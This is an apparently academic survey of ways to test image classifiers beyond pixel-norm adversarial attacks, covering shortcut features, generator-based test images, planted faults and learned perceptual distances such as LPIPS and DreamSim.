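A norm-bounded test can only show that the network's answer changes when the pixels change by less than the budget. To show that the network relies on the sky, a tester has to change the sky and leave the building alone, which takes a large change in pixel values. If the sky fills a third of a 224 by 224 pixel photograph, it covers 50,176 values, at three colour values per pixel. Changing each value by 0.2, roughly enough to turn blue into grey, changes the image by 0.2 × √50,176 ≈ 45 in l_2, fifteen times the usual limit of 3. In l_infinity the change is 0.2, more than three times the usual limit of 16/255.

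Suppose a network's answer f(x) depends only on s(x), the cloudiness of the sky in an image x. If s has the same value for every image in a norm ball, then f is constant throughout the ball and every test in it passes. A certificate for that ball would also be correct, even though the network ignores the building in the image.

A real network has to compute cloudiness from pixels, and small, carefully chosen changes to them can disturb that calculation. A norm-bounded test might therefore make the network call a palace a castle. But the altered picture would still show a clear sky, so the tester would see the mistake without any sign of what caused it.

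A shortcut can even improve a network's results on norm-bounded tests. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, tinted CIFAR-10 images by raising every value in one colour channel by 0.25. They tinted most images from five classes red and most from the other five green, then trained networks on them in the ordinary way. When they attacked test images that had the same mix of tints, the networks trained with the strongest link between tint and class were the most accurate. Their advantage was up to four times as large under attack as on unattacked images.

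An attacker who keeps to the budget cannot remove the shortcut, as in the simplified task that Tramèr and colleagues analysed. Replacing a red tint with a green one changes 2,048 of the image's 3,072 values by 0.25, which is eight times the usual l_infinity budget for CIFAR-10. A tester who ranked these networks by accuracy under attack would have chosen the one that depended most on the tint. Moayeri and colleagues call the example contrived, but they found the same effect with brightness and, for nearly all the networks they tried, with the backgrounds of photographs.

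### Changing what a generated picture shows

Dunn and colleagues used BigGAN, a generator trained on ImageNet. It has 18 layers, and its early layers mostly control large features such as the shape and position of objects, while the later ones control edges, colours and textures. To make a test, their program follows these steps:

1. Give BigGAN a label, such as "palace", and a random vector. It produces a new picture of a palace, which the network under test classifies correctly.
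2. Choose a wrong answer for the network to give, such as "castle".
3. Generate the picture again, but add a number to each value that the first six layers pass on. These added numbers all start at zero.
4. Follow gradients to move the added numbers in the direction that raises the network's confidence in "castle".
5. Repeat until the network prefers "castle" to every other label by a set margin.

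In symbols, layer i normally turns the previous layer's output into gᵢ(oᵢ₋₁). The program uses gᵢ(oᵢ₋₁) + pᵢ instead, and follows gradients to reduce

L(p) = max over y ≠ t of f_y(x) − f_t(x) + c

Here f_y(x) is the network's confidence in label y for the altered picture x, t is the chosen wrong label and c is the margin. The search succeeds when L falls below zero. A test took 0.8 minutes on average.

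Nobody checks whether each altered picture still shows a palace. The researchers assume it does because the added numbers are small, as measured by the l_2 length of the whole list. The method therefore still relies on a norm, but this norm measures changes inside the generator, where a small change can move a cloud or reshape a tower. They did not need to enforce a limit during the search, because the numbers start at zero and grow slowly. As evidence that the label usually survives, they cite their own earlier experiments, in which people judged that about 80% of the altered images had kept their label.

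### Eight planted faults

Nobody has a complete list of the faults in a real network, so it is hard to tell how many a set of tests has missed. Software engineers therefore plant faults of their own and count how many the tests find, a practice called mutation testing. According to *DeepMetis* (2021), tests that miss a planted fault would probably also miss a real fault like it. *Quality-Driven Selective Mutation for Deep Learning* (2026) points out that the planted faults need to be both realistic and hard to detect, or finding them proves little.

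Dunn and colleagues planted eight faults, each in a separate network. For one fault, they collected photographs of castles and palaces, labelled each one "palace" if the sky was clear and "castle" if it was cloudy, regardless of the building, and trained a network on them. They confirmed that the network did well on new photographs that followed the sky rule and badly on photographs that reversed it. They planted the other faults the same way, using several hundred images for each.

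They generated 200 tests for each network, half in each direction. They compared every altered picture with its original and recorded whether the planted feature had visibly changed in the way expected from the fault.

| First label and its false clue | Second label and its false clue | First to second | Second to first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alp: strong colours | Volcano: weak colours | 94% | 88% |
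| Palace: clear sky | Castle: cloudy sky | 67% | 73% |
| Wolf: snow | Husky: grass | 68% | 36% |
| Orange: leaves | Lemon: no leaves | 69% | 11% |
| Screen: switched on | Monitor: switched off | 48% | 32% |
| German shepherd: tongue in | Golden retriever: tongue out | 25% | 34% |
| Coffee mug: handle on right | Cup: handle on left | 15% | 16% |
| Screwdriver: slopes down | Ballpoint pen: slopes up | 21% | 9% |

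The search only raises the network's confidence in the wrong label, with no instruction to alter the sky. Yet when it changed the label from "palace" to "castle", the sky became noticeably cloudier in 67% of the tests, and when it changed "castle" to "palace", the sky cleared in 73%. A tester who looked through these pairs would repeatedly see the sky change, and could reasonably suspect that the network was using the weather to tell castles from palaces.

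The researchers suggest two reasons for the lower rates. A network may have learned another clue that happened to accompany the intended one, or BigGAN may be bad at making the necessary change. For instance, BigGAN readily removes the leaves around an orange but seldom produces a lemon surrounded by leaves.

### How much the rates prove

Dunn and colleagues judged the pictures themselves, which they acknowledge is subjective, and published many of them so that readers could check. A more serious limitation is that they knew which feature to look for, whereas a tester searching for an unknown fault would have to notice the pattern unprompted.

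Finding such faults can be difficult even with hints. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted twelve faults in an ImageNet network. One made it label any picture with a smiley face as a bullfrog, and another made it label pictures containing a fork as a cicada. They used nine tools to produce images meant to reveal the triggers, and asked 1,000 people to pick each trigger from eight options. Tools that build images with a generator were among the best, but no tool led people to the right answer more than half the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Casper and colleagues also warn that real faults may be harder to find, because networks learn planted triggers unusually strongly.

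Dunn and colleagues also give no baseline detection rates for a network without the planted fault. These are needed because almost any altered picture will have somewhat stronger or weaker colours than the original. Chance can't explain the result for alps and volcanoes, where the colours usually weakened in one direction and strengthened in the other, but it might explain a good part of the 9% for pens that became screwdrivers.

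The reported 0% detection rate for existing methods comes from an argument rather than from running those methods on the eight networks. The scoring almost guarantees this result for norm-bounded tests, since a test counts only if the feature visibly changes. A better comparison would have given testers the failures from both methods and asked them to name the fault, though it would be surprising if anyone could name the sky fault from images of palaces with invisible noise.

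The researchers extend the claim to tests that use fixed, named changes, such as artificial fog, which makes it too broad. Mirroring a photograph moves a mug's handle from right to left and reverses the slope of a screwdriver, without changing what either object is. Weakening a photograph's colours, as Hosseini and Poovendran did, would probably expose the alp and volcano fault. Simple programs could therefore reach three of the eight faults, including the two that the generator was worst at revealing. The other five require a change to one part of the scene, such as the sky, the ground or a dog's tongue.

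### Tests of a network without planted faults

Dunn and colleagues also tested EfficientNet-B4, then one of the most accurate ImageNet classifiers, on the same pairs of labels, generating at least 200 failing tests for each pair. This time the changes followed no rule that a person could easily name. The researchers had expected this, since the features a network uses need not be ones that people have words for, but it means that they could not tell from the tests why the failures occurred.

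The altered pictures made from 1,000 starting images all lay well beyond the usual limits on pixel distance from the originals, in both l_2 and l_infinity. Many of the l_infinity distances were close to 1, the largest possible.

Different test images might still expose the same underlying weakness. To check, the researchers ran the tests on two adversarially trained ResNet50 networks, one trained with an l_2 budget of 3 and the other with an l_infinity budget of 4/255. If one weakness caused both kinds of failure, training that reduced one kind of failure should also reduce the other. The table shows the accuracy of both networks.

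| Tests made to fool | Network that answered | Pixel tests | Generator tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B4 | l_2-trained | 56% | 27% |
| EfficientNet-B4 | l_infinity-trained | 53% | 24% |
| Ordinary ResNet50 | l_2-trained | 36% | 25% |
| Ordinary ResNet50 | l_infinity-trained | 32% | 22% |

In the earlier experiments, reported in *Evaluating Robustness to Context-Sensitive Feature Perturbations of Different Granularities* (Dunn, Hanu and colleagues, 2020), the two norm-trained networks were 57.9% and 55.5% accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Compared with these results, the pixel tests made for EfficientNet-B4 hardly lowered their accuracy, while the generator tests cut it by about half.

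Both networks are much less accurate than EfficientNet-B4, which scores 85.2%, so they might do worse on generated pictures in general. The published comparison does not include their accuracy on the unaltered pictures, but the 2020 study provides a rough substitute because it kept only pictures that the network under test had classified correctly. From the same list of labels and random vectors, it kept roughly 210 pictures for EfficientNet-B4, and roughly 190 and 165 for the two norm-trained networks. Lower accuracy on generated pictures in general is therefore unlikely to explain the whole drop.

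Wrong labels are a bigger worry. In the 2020 study, five people voted on each picture. They rejected about 28% of the unaltered pictures for not showing the intended object, although the network had classified them as that object. If a fifth of the remaining pictures no longer matched their labels after being altered, only about 58% of the tests would be valid.

That figure may not carry over to the later tests. The 2020 study used randomly chosen labels, and BigGAN may generate better images of castles and oranges than of the average ImageNet class. On the other hand, the 2020 study also chose the wrong answers at random, so the search might look for an image of a volcano that a network classifies as a goldfish. Changing a network's answer from "palace" to "castle" is riskier, because the search can succeed by generating an actual castle.

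Suppose that a fifth of the labels are wrong, and that the l_2-trained network gave the true answer on every mislabelled test but was marked wrong. Its accuracy on the tests made for EfficientNet-B4 would then rise from 27% to 47%, still below the 56% for pixel tests. If 42% of the labels were wrong, its accuracy would rise to 69%, removing the gap. For the tests made for ResNet50, an error rate of a fifth would be enough to remove the gap, raising accuracy from 25% to 45%, compared with 36% for pixel tests. These assumptions are extreme, but they make the narrower ResNet50 gap weak evidence on its own.

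The size of the changes may also matter. Small pixel changes designed for one network often have little effect on another, but a large change to shapes and colours could confuse almost any network. Dunn and colleagues attribute the lower scores on ResNet50's pixel tests to the design it shares with the norm-trained networks. If they are right, part of the 56% reflects the difference between EfficientNet-B4 and ResNet50 rather than the benefit of adversarial training. Giving the same tests to another ordinary network would have helped separate these two effects.

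### Whether norm-based training makes shortcuts worse

Dunn and colleagues made a more direct comparison in the 2020 study. They measured how far, on average, they had to change BigGAN's internal values before a network gave a chosen wrong answer. In separate experiments, they changed the early layers, which control coarse features, and the late layers, which control fine ones. Larger numbers mean a more robust network, but only numbers in the same column are comparable.

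| Network | Coarse changes (first six layers) | Fine changes (last six layers) |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B4 | 97 | 24 |
| ResNet50, ordinary | 89 | 7.4 |
| ResNet50, l_2-trained | 33 | 141 |
| ResNet50, l_infinity-trained | 29 | 102 |

Adversarial training made ResNet50 at least thirteen times as resistant to fine changes, but coarse changes about a third as large as before could now fool it. The researchers suggest that an ordinary network relies mainly on fine details such as texture. Norm-based training teaches it to ignore these, so it depends more on coarse features, including unreliable ones. On MNIST, the same kind of training did not affect resistance to coarse changes, perhaps because small pictures of digits have fewer coarse features to rely on.

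Norm-trained networks are less accurate, which may in itself make them easier to fool, so Moayeri and colleagues allowed for this difference. They examined twenty norm-trained networks, all versions of ResNet18 or ResNet50. The ratio of the networks' accuracy on blurred and noisy photographs to their accuracy on ordinary photographs was roughly constant. On photographs of household objects in unusual positions and surroundings, the norm-trained networks lost proportionally more accuracy than ordinary networks did.

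They also tested the networks on ImageNet-9, an existing set of images that places objects on new backgrounds. When a random background replaced one typical of the object's class, an ordinary ResNet50 lost 9.7% of its accuracy, and a network trained with an l_2 budget of 5 lost 18.9%. Measured in percentage points, nine of the ten l_2-trained networks lost more accuracy than the matching ordinary network, but only five of the ten l_infinity-trained ones did.

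Their analysis of a linear model suggests why the norm matters. Suppose the model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results, and an attacker may change the features by up to ε in an l_p norm. The attacker can then increase the size of the model's error by

ε · ‖θ‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

and θ is the list of weights. Take two features, one showing the object and the other its background, that usually have the same value. A model can put a weight of 1 on the object, or 0.5 on each. Under an l_2 attack, the first choice adds ε to the error and the second only 0.71ε, so training favours using the background too. Under an l_infinity attack, both add ε, and the advantage disappears. It returns if the background feature has a larger numerical range, because a smaller weight then has the same effect on the answer.

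Tests on edited photographs gave similar results. In *ImageNet-E*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) used a generative model to change the background, size, position or direction of the animals in 4,352 ImageNet photographs. More complicated backgrounds reduced accuracy by an average of 9.23%, and some networks trained for robustness did worse on the edited photographs than ordinary networks did.

However, the harm isn't inevitable. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, analysed linear classifiers and tested their conclusions on artificial data. Training on l_infinity perturbations reduced reliance on a spurious feature when that feature was only moderately correlated with the label. It could also help when the correlation was very strong, if the genuine feature was easy to learn.

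### Later searches for shortcuts

More recent tools look for shortcuts by changing one visible feature at a time. Chen, Weissl and Stocco (2026), in *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models*, call a feature spurious if changing it does not change the correct label but shifts the network's score by more than a set threshold. This definition catches reliance on a shortcut even when the network's prediction stays correct. Their tool, Detect, adjusts one setting at a time in the image generator StyleGAN, and an AI model that accepts images and text classifies each change as relevant or irrelevant to the task.

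They tried it on two networks that recognise eyeglasses in photographs of faces, the first with 99.7% accuracy and the second with 99.2%. Of the settings that strongly affected each network's score, 65% were relevant to glasses for the first network and 41% for the second. The rest changed things like eyebrow height or lighting. The second network therefore seems to depend much more on irrelevant features, even though the two are almost equally accurate on ordinary test photographs. These percentages depend on the AI model's judgements and on StyleGAN's imperfect separation of one feature from another.

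Changes that reveal a shortcut have to be visible. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) requires this of any altered image meant to show what a network relies on. In the eyeglasses tests, pixel values typically changed by about 0.08. If the values run from 0 to 1, that is roughly ten times the change per value that an l_2 budget of 3 allows when spread evenly over an ImageNet photograph.

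Chen and colleagues compared Detect with another generator-based tool and with a method that maps which pixels influence an answer, but not with norm-bounded tests. Casper and colleagues also left norm-bounded tests out of their comparison. The experiment with tinted CIFAR-10 images comes closest to a measured comparison. The researchers planted a visible shortcut in the images and ran norm-bounded attacks on the networks that had learned it, and the attacks made those networks look better.

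## Distances learned from neural networks and human judgements

A tester can keep the budget and replace only the distance. A program passes both images through a neural network and compares the numbers the network computes along the way, instead of subtracting one image's pixels from the other's. These numbers depend on edges, textures and parts of objects, so two pictures that look alike may produce similar numbers even if their pixels differ a lot. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (Zhang, Isola and colleagues, 2018) introduced the best-known distance of this kind, LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity).

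### How LPIPS compares two images

LPIPS starts from a network that someone has already trained, usually to classify photographs. Each layer turns an image into a grid. At every position in the grid is a list of numbers that records how strongly the layer responds to different patterns there. The program then calculates the distance in four steps:

1. Pass both images through the network and keep the outputs of several layers.
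2. Rescale the list at each position to a length of 1, so that the mix of patterns matters but not their overall strength.
3. Subtract the lists at matching positions and multiply each difference by a weight for that pattern.
4. Square the results and add them up at each position, average over the positions in each layer, and add the layers together.

In symbols,

d(x, x₀) = Σₗ (1 / HₗWₗ) Σᵢⱼ ‖wₗ ⊙ (yₗᵢⱼ − y⁰ₗᵢⱼ)‖₂²

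Here l is the layer number, Hₗ and Wₗ are the height and width of that layer's grid, and i and j give the position in it. The rescaled lists for the two images are y and y⁰, wₗ holds the weights, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries.

The weights come from human choices. Zhang and colleagues showed people a 64-by-64-pixel patch of a photograph and two distorted versions of it, and asked which version was closer to the original. The distortions included noise, blur, shifts, colour changes and the flaws that image-processing networks introduce. People took about three seconds per choice. The dataset contains about 484,000 of these choices, and a smaller experiment added about 29,000 judgements of whether two patches were the same.

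The researchers scored each distance by the share of people who chose the version it measured as closer to the original. If four out of five people chose that version, the distance scored 80%. Guessing would score 50% on average. The l_2 norm scored 63.2% and SSIM 63.1%, while features from three classification networks scored between 67.0% and 68.9% before any weights were fitted. A typical person would score 73.9%, so the best of the three networks, AlexNet, closed about half of the gap between l_2 and a person. Networks with random settings did little better than the older measures.

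Fitting the weights to the human choices helped a little more. Retraining the whole network on those choices improved its score on the artificial distortions, but made it worse at judging the output of real image-processing programs. LPIPS therefore gets most of its usefulness from the original training on photographs.

### A perceptual budget for tests and training

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi used LPIPS as a budget in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*. They left out the fitted weights, collected all the rescaled layer outputs for an image x into one long list, φ(x), and measured the l_2 distance between two such lists. An altered image x' counts as a failing test of a network f if

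f(x') ≠ y and ‖φ(x') − φ(x)‖₂ ≤ ε

where y is the original label. Images that satisfy the second condition form an irregular region, and moving a stray image back to its nearest point is much harder than it is for a norm ball. Their strongest attack therefore uses a penalty. It follows gradients to maximise

L(x') − λ · max(0, ‖φ(x') − φ(x)‖₂ − ε)

where L is large when the network is wrong. The penalty is zero inside the budget and grows with the distance outside it. If the search ends outside, the program makes λ ten times larger and tries again.

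Their training method, perceptual adversarial training, keeps the two-level problem of Mądry and colleagues but replaces the norm ball with this region. The distance can come from a separate network or from the layers of the network being trained. In the second case, the distance changes during training.

To test whether LPIPS reflects what people notice, the researchers collected about 14,000 judgements of ImageNet photographs and altered versions. Participants saw one image for a second, a blank screen for a quarter of a second, and then the other image for a second, and said whether the two were the same. The alterations came from seven kinds of attack at three strengths each. The average LPIPS distance for an attack, calculated with AlexNet, had a correlation of 0.94 with the share of pairs that people called different. Even LPIPS distances calculated with an untrained network matched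 people's judgements better than l_2 did.

This correlation is between averages, which hide differences between photographs, but a tester applies the budget to single images. The budget also doesn't determine how visible a change is. At a budget of 0.5, people noticed 27% of the changes from the penalty-based attack but 9% of those from a second perceptual attack, perhaps partly because the second attack used less of its budget.

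The researchers then tested networks on five kinds of attack that perceptual training had not used: l_infinity, l_2, warping, recolouring, and changes to the frequencies that JPEG files store. The table gives the networks' accuracy on a 100-class version of ImageNet. An image counts in the "all five" column only if the network classified it correctly under every attack.

| Training | Unaltered | l_infinity | Warping | Recolouring | All five | Perceptual attack |
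|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| l_infinity | 81.7% | 55.7% | 4.6% | 37.5% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| l_2 | 75.3% | 46.1% | 22.8% | 31.2% | 12.3% | 0.5% |
| Perceptual | 72.6% | 45.0% | 51.3% | 45.1% | 32.5% | 2.4% |

Perceptual training gave up some resistance to l_infinity attacks and some accuracy on unaltered photographs, but it protected far better against warping. The researchers explain this by comparing distances. Attacks that people notice about equally often have similar LPIPS distances but very different pixel distances, so a norm ball would have to be huge to include them all. (The attacks in the table are not all equally hard to see, since participants noticed 42% of the recolourings but only 11% of the l_infinity changes.)

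The benefit depends heavily on the exact budget. During training, the researchers used a faster attack that sometimes exceeded the budget. When they forced it to stay within the budget on CIFAR-10, accuracy against all four attacks they used on that dataset fell from 21.9% to 5.8%. They also measured how many extra errors each kind of random corruption caused. On both CIFAR-10 and the 100-class version of ImageNet, perceptually trained networks did better than ordinary ones on noise, blur and digital distortions. On weather effects such as fog and snow, they did better on CIFAR-10 but slightly worse on the ImageNet version.

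### Why another study favoured a pixel norm

These results seem to contradict Sen and colleagues, who found that network features fitted people's responses worse than the l_3 norm on pixels. But those features came only from the last internal layer of Inception V3, which doesn't keep a grid of positions. By that stage, a classifier can discard visible differences that don't affect the label. The version of LPIPS that did best in the other study combines five layers of AlexNet, including early ones, and compares them position by position.

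The altered images also differed. Sen and colleagues included attacks on the same network that supplied the distance, while Laidlaw and colleagues mostly used AlexNet to measure attacks on other networks, and used many more photographs.

Participants also had different tasks. Sen and colleagues had people stop each change when it became just visible, so a good distance had to give every change the same value at that point. A high correlation between averages is an easier standard to meet, because the distance only has to rise as more people notice the change.

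Laidlaw and colleagues compared LPIPS with l_2 and SSIM but not with l_3, and Sen and colleagues did not test LPIPS. Both findings can therefore be right, and neither study shows whether LPIPS or l_3 is closer to human vision.

### Judging what whole pictures show

Zhang and colleagues chose small patches partly to keep the meaning of the pictures from influencing people's choices. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) accordingly uses their dataset as a test of low-level similarity. DreamSim, a distance that Fu and colleagues introduced in 2023, is meant to compare the content of whole pictures. As Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023) explain in *LipSim*, it joins the outputs of three large image networks (DINO, CLIP and OpenCLIP) into one list f(x) and calculates

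d(x₁, x₂) = 1 − cos(f(x₁), f(x₂))

The cosine is 1 when two lists point in the same direction, so the distance is 0. Fu and colleagues tuned the networks on NIGHTS, a dataset in which people chose which of two generated pictures was more like a third. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) report in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* that these pictures vary in features such as pose, perspective, the number of items, and the shape and colour of objects.

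DreamSim handles small shifts much better than pixel measures do. In *MS-GS* (2025), a study of software that draws a scene from new viewpoints, shifting an image by a few pixels sharply worsened its SSIM score and its score on a measure based on mean squared error. The DreamSim distance hardly changed, but it did respond when the researchers added blurred blobs. In *Generating metamers of human scene understanding* (2026), people were more likely to call a generated scene the same as the original when the DreamSim distance between the two was smaller.

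How well any of these distances works depends on what people are judging. *AlignFace* (2026) compared several distances with human ratings of how similar faces looked. DreamSim did slightly better than LPIPS, and both did better than SSIM, but a distance built for faces did best. *Setting the Stage* (2025) describes a task in which new people or objects may enter a picture as long as the background stays the same. DreamSim agreed with human choices 90.85% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash, an AI model, agreed 95.63% of the time when it judged the scene separately from permitted changes in the foreground.

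People also disagree with one another about similarity. *Alignment of visual brain encoding models with individual perceptual similarity judgments* (2026) tuned a separate copy of DreamSim to each of eight people. This raised the average correlation with a person's own judgements from about 0.25 to 0.31, with an improvement for all eight. *CLPIPS* (2026) similarly retunes LPIPS on people's rankings of AI-generated images, because existing distances still don't fully match the judgements that particular users make for particular tasks. A tester who uses one of these distances therefore has to decide whose judgements it should match, and for what purpose.

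### Fooling the distance

A distance that comes from a neural network can be wrong in the same ways as the networks under test. It may be small for two pictures that look completely different, so that invalid tests fall within the allowed distance, or large for two pictures that look the same, so that useful tests are excluded.

*E-LPIPS* (2019) reports two kinds of attack on LPIPS, tested on 30 photographs. The first produced images that looked wildly different from a photograph but stayed at a fixed LPIPS distance from it. The second kept the change to a photograph small in l_2 and increased the LPIPS distance as far as possible. With features from the network VGG, this distance reached 3.1 times the average between photographs in the dataset. By LPIPS, a nearly identical copy was thus much further from the original than a typical unrelated photograph was. The paper's own version of LPIPS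 averages the distance over many random transformations of the images. Against this version, the first attack could move an image only about a fifth as far in l_2.

Ghildyal and Liu (2023), in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, measured how often such attacks reverse a comparison. They took 12,227 examples from the dataset behind LPIPS on which the human judges were unanimous. They then altered the distorted patch that the distance had ranked closer to the original, until the distance ranked the other patch closer. They limited the change in any pixel value to about 4 steps out of 255 and judged the changes imperceptible. The last column counts comparisons where a distance matched the human choice both before and after the attack.

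| Distance | Right before the attack | Correct choices reversed | Right before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| l_2 | 80% | 24% | 61% |
| SSIM | 81% | 54% | 38% |
| LPIPS (AlexNet) | 92% | 78% | 20% |
| LPIPS (VGG) | 90% | 88% | 11% |
| DISTS | 91% | 21% | 72% |

LPIPS was much more accurate than l_2 before the attack but much less accurate after it. A learned distance doesn't have to be this fragile, since DISTS, which is also based on network features, was almost as accurate as LPIPS before the attack and more resistant to it than l_2. Its designers made it less sensitive to exact positions by comparing statistics of the whole image. DISTS was less reliable when the attacker could change one pixel by any amount. That attack reversed 67% of its correct choices, compared with 43% for l_2 and 82% for LPIPS with AlexNet.

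Attacks designed for one distance carry over only partly to others. The researchers warped 2,726 image patches and then altered their pixels to fool the AlexNet version of LPIPS. The strongest of these attacks reversed 43% of the VGG version's correct choices, 33% of DISTS's and 12% of l_2's. Checking a test image with a second, unrelated distance would therefore catch some of the invalid tests that the first misses.

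### Hardened distances

The obvious remedy is to train the distance adversarially. Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *R-LPIPS*, refitted the weights of LPIPS while attacking one of the patches in each comparison. On patches distorted by image-processing networks, an l_infinity attack of 8/255 lowered ordinary LPIPS's agreement with people from 83.5% to 68.4%, and R-LPIPS's from 83.0% to 74.8%.

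The researchers also used R-LPIPS to limit how much attacks could change images when testing perceptually trained CIFAR-10 networks. With ordinary LPIPS and a limit of 0.5, the networks kept between 2.1% and 26.6% accuracy, depending on the attack and the network. With R-LPIPS and the same numerical limit, they kept between 0.0% and 4.3%. However, R-LPIPS gives much smaller values than LPIPS to the same changes, so a limit of 0.5 allows much larger changes. The lower accuracy may come mostly from these larger changes rather than from a flaw in the earlier training. The researchers say the altered images look unchanged, but report no human study of them.

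In another example, they changed the pixel values of ImageNet photographs by up to 0.05, about 13 steps out of 255, and nearly all the altered images had an LPIPS distance of more than 0.5 from the originals. They treat changes of this size as nearly invisible, but in the study by Laidlaw and colleagues, people called the original and altered images different in 39% of cases with changes of only 8 steps. Some of the large distances may therefore have been justified.

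LipSim, a later distance from the same group, comes with a proof. It uses a network whose output can never move further than its input does in l_2, and whose output list always has a length of 1. The researchers trained it to imitate DreamSim and then tuned it on NIGHTS. If someone changes one image by δ, the output moves by at most ‖δ‖₂, and so does the distance:

|d(x₁ + δ, x₂) − d(x₁, x₂)| ≤ ‖δ‖₂

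The certificate therefore measures the size of the attack with the same pixel norm that the learned distance was meant to replace. It also covers only small changes. The usual l_2 limit for attacks on ImageNet is 3, but LipSim distances run from 0 to 2, so a guarantee that the distance changes by at most 3 is true of any attack. Croce and colleagues add that both R-LPIPS and LipSim lose considerable accuracy on unattacked images.

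They avoided this loss by taking versions of CLIP and DINO that resist l_infinity changes of 4/255 and using their outputs directly as distances, without training them on human judgements. On NIGHTS, one ordinary CLIP model picked the same image as people 85.1% of the time, and a hardened version did so 91.1%. When an attacker could alter the reference image by up to 4/255, the ordinary model's accuracy fell to zero and the hardened version's to 71.8%. The hardened version was still 70.6% accurate against l_2 changes of size 3, which its training had not included.

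Norm-bounded training thus made the distance agree better with people, even though pixel norms agree with them poorly. The hardened model did much worse on the small distorted patches used for LPIPS, where the same l_infinity attack reduced its accuracy from 74.1% to 20.3%, well below chance. Testers still don't have a distance for fine differences in image quality that an attacker can't exploit.

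### What a perceptual budget still leaves out

A learned distance allows some harmless changes that a pixel norm excludes. *Demiguise Attack* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2021) used the learned distance LPIPS as a penalty while searching for images that fool a classifier. The resulting changes were much larger in pixel values than those from an l_2 attack but harder to see, and some resembled changes in lighting or contrast. Changes like these are closer to what a camera would record than pixel noise is.

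But Laidlaw and colleagues designed their budget to approximate the changes that people cannot see. They explicitly leave out visible changes that preserve the label, such as a sticker on part of the picture. Tests that use a perceptual budget small enough to keep changes invisible will therefore miss any fault that appears only when the scene visibly changes, such as a network's reliance on the sky to recognise a palace.

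If the allowed distance is raised, a change within it may alter the correct label. Changing a few pixels can turn a 3 into a 5, even though the two digits still look much alike. There is also no single right answer to which things are most alike. Zhang and colleagues ask whether a red circle is closer to a red square or to a blue circle. A program that sorts shapes should give the red circle the same label as the blue circle, while a program that sorts colours should give it the same label as the red square. A fixed distance ranks the pairs the same way for both programs.

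DreamSim measures more than image quality, but the human judgements it was trained on count differences in pose and in the number of objects. Someone comparing photographs may well find a standing dog more like a standing wolf than like the same dog curled up asleep. A distance that reproduced this judgement would put the wolf inside any budget large enough to include the sleeping dog. Closer agreement with people about similarity would not solve this problem. Tramèr and colleagues proved that a distance that did solve it for every image would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier.

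*Benchmarking Image Similarity Metrics for Novel View Synthesis Applications* (2025) notes that DreamSim penalises flaws in prominent objects more than flaws in the background. This would help a tester who wants to put clouds behind a palace, but it could also mean that removing a distant bird from an image labelled "bird" adds little to the distance. To choose a safe budget, a tester would need to know the distance at which people start to label altered images differently, but neither Zhang and colleagues nor Laidlaw and colleagues asked people what the altered images showed.

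## Generating varied test images and checking their labels

A generator can put clouds behind a palace or turn a dog to face the camera, but it is hard to know what the new picture shows. A tester can start from a labelled picture and assume that the generator's changes preserve the label, or request a picture of a particular thing and assume that the generator produces one. Several studies have checked these assumptions by showing the generated pictures to people, who often disagreed with the assumed labels.

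### Moving a digit through latent space

Suppose a tester has a picture of a handwritten 5 and wants to find a similar 5 that fools a network. Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, trained a generator G that turns 64 numbers into a digit, and a second network, the inverter I, that turns a digit back into 64 numbers. Their simplest search works like this:

1. Encode the picture x as the vector I(x).
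2. Pick 5,000 random points in latent space within a distance of 0.01 of I(x).
3. Decode each point into a picture with G and run the network f on it.
4. If f still gives the answer it gave for x every time, widen the range by 0.01 and try again.
5. Once some pictures change the answer, keep the one whose point is closest to I(x).

In symbols, the search looks for

z* = the z with the smallest ‖z − I(x)‖ such that f(G(z)) ≠ f(x)

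and the new test is G(z*).

In one case, the search made the vertical stroke of a 5 fainter, and LeNet, a small network with 98.7% accuracy on MNIST, classified the result as a 3. This shows a tester which stroke the network relies on, which pixel noise would not. But a 5 that has lost its vertical stroke completely is nearly a 3, so the tester still needs to ask people who haven't seen the original which digit the new picture shows. Running the network on G(I(x)), the picture decoded without any movement, is also useful because the inverter and generator don't reproduce the original exactly, and that alone may change the network's answer.

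Labels are even less certain for photographs. Zhao and colleagues trained a network to tell churches from towers, then searched for pictures that reversed its answer. To change the answer from "church" to "tower", the search sharpened roofs, narrowed buildings or turned a tree into a tower. If the picture now contains a tower, the network's new answer may be correct.

The search for inputs that fool a network tends to move further from the original image when the network is more accurate. Zhao and colleagues noticed that the digits that fooled LeNet looked less like the originals than those that fooled a classifier with only 90% accuracy. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, report from their earlier work that failing tests were more likely to be invalid when the network under test was good. A tool that works well on a weak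 network may therefore need to be checked again on a better one.

### Starting from a label or from paired photographs

With a generator that takes a label, a tester doesn't need an existing picture. Song, Shu and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, used such a generator to search for images that people would give one label, s, and the network under test another, t. Starting from a random vector z⁰, their program looks for a vector z that minimises

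−log f(t | g(z, s)) + λ₁ · average of max(|zᵢ − zᵢ⁰| − ε, 0) − λ₂ · log c(s | g(z, s))

Here g(z, s) is the generated image, and f(t | ·) is the network's confidence in the wrong label. The middle term penalises any latent value that moves more than ε from its starting point, mainly to stop every search from ending at the same image. The last term favours images that c, another classifier trained alongside the generator, still recognises as s. c stands in for a human judge, which helps only if c and f make different mistakes, as Song and colleagues hoped they would.

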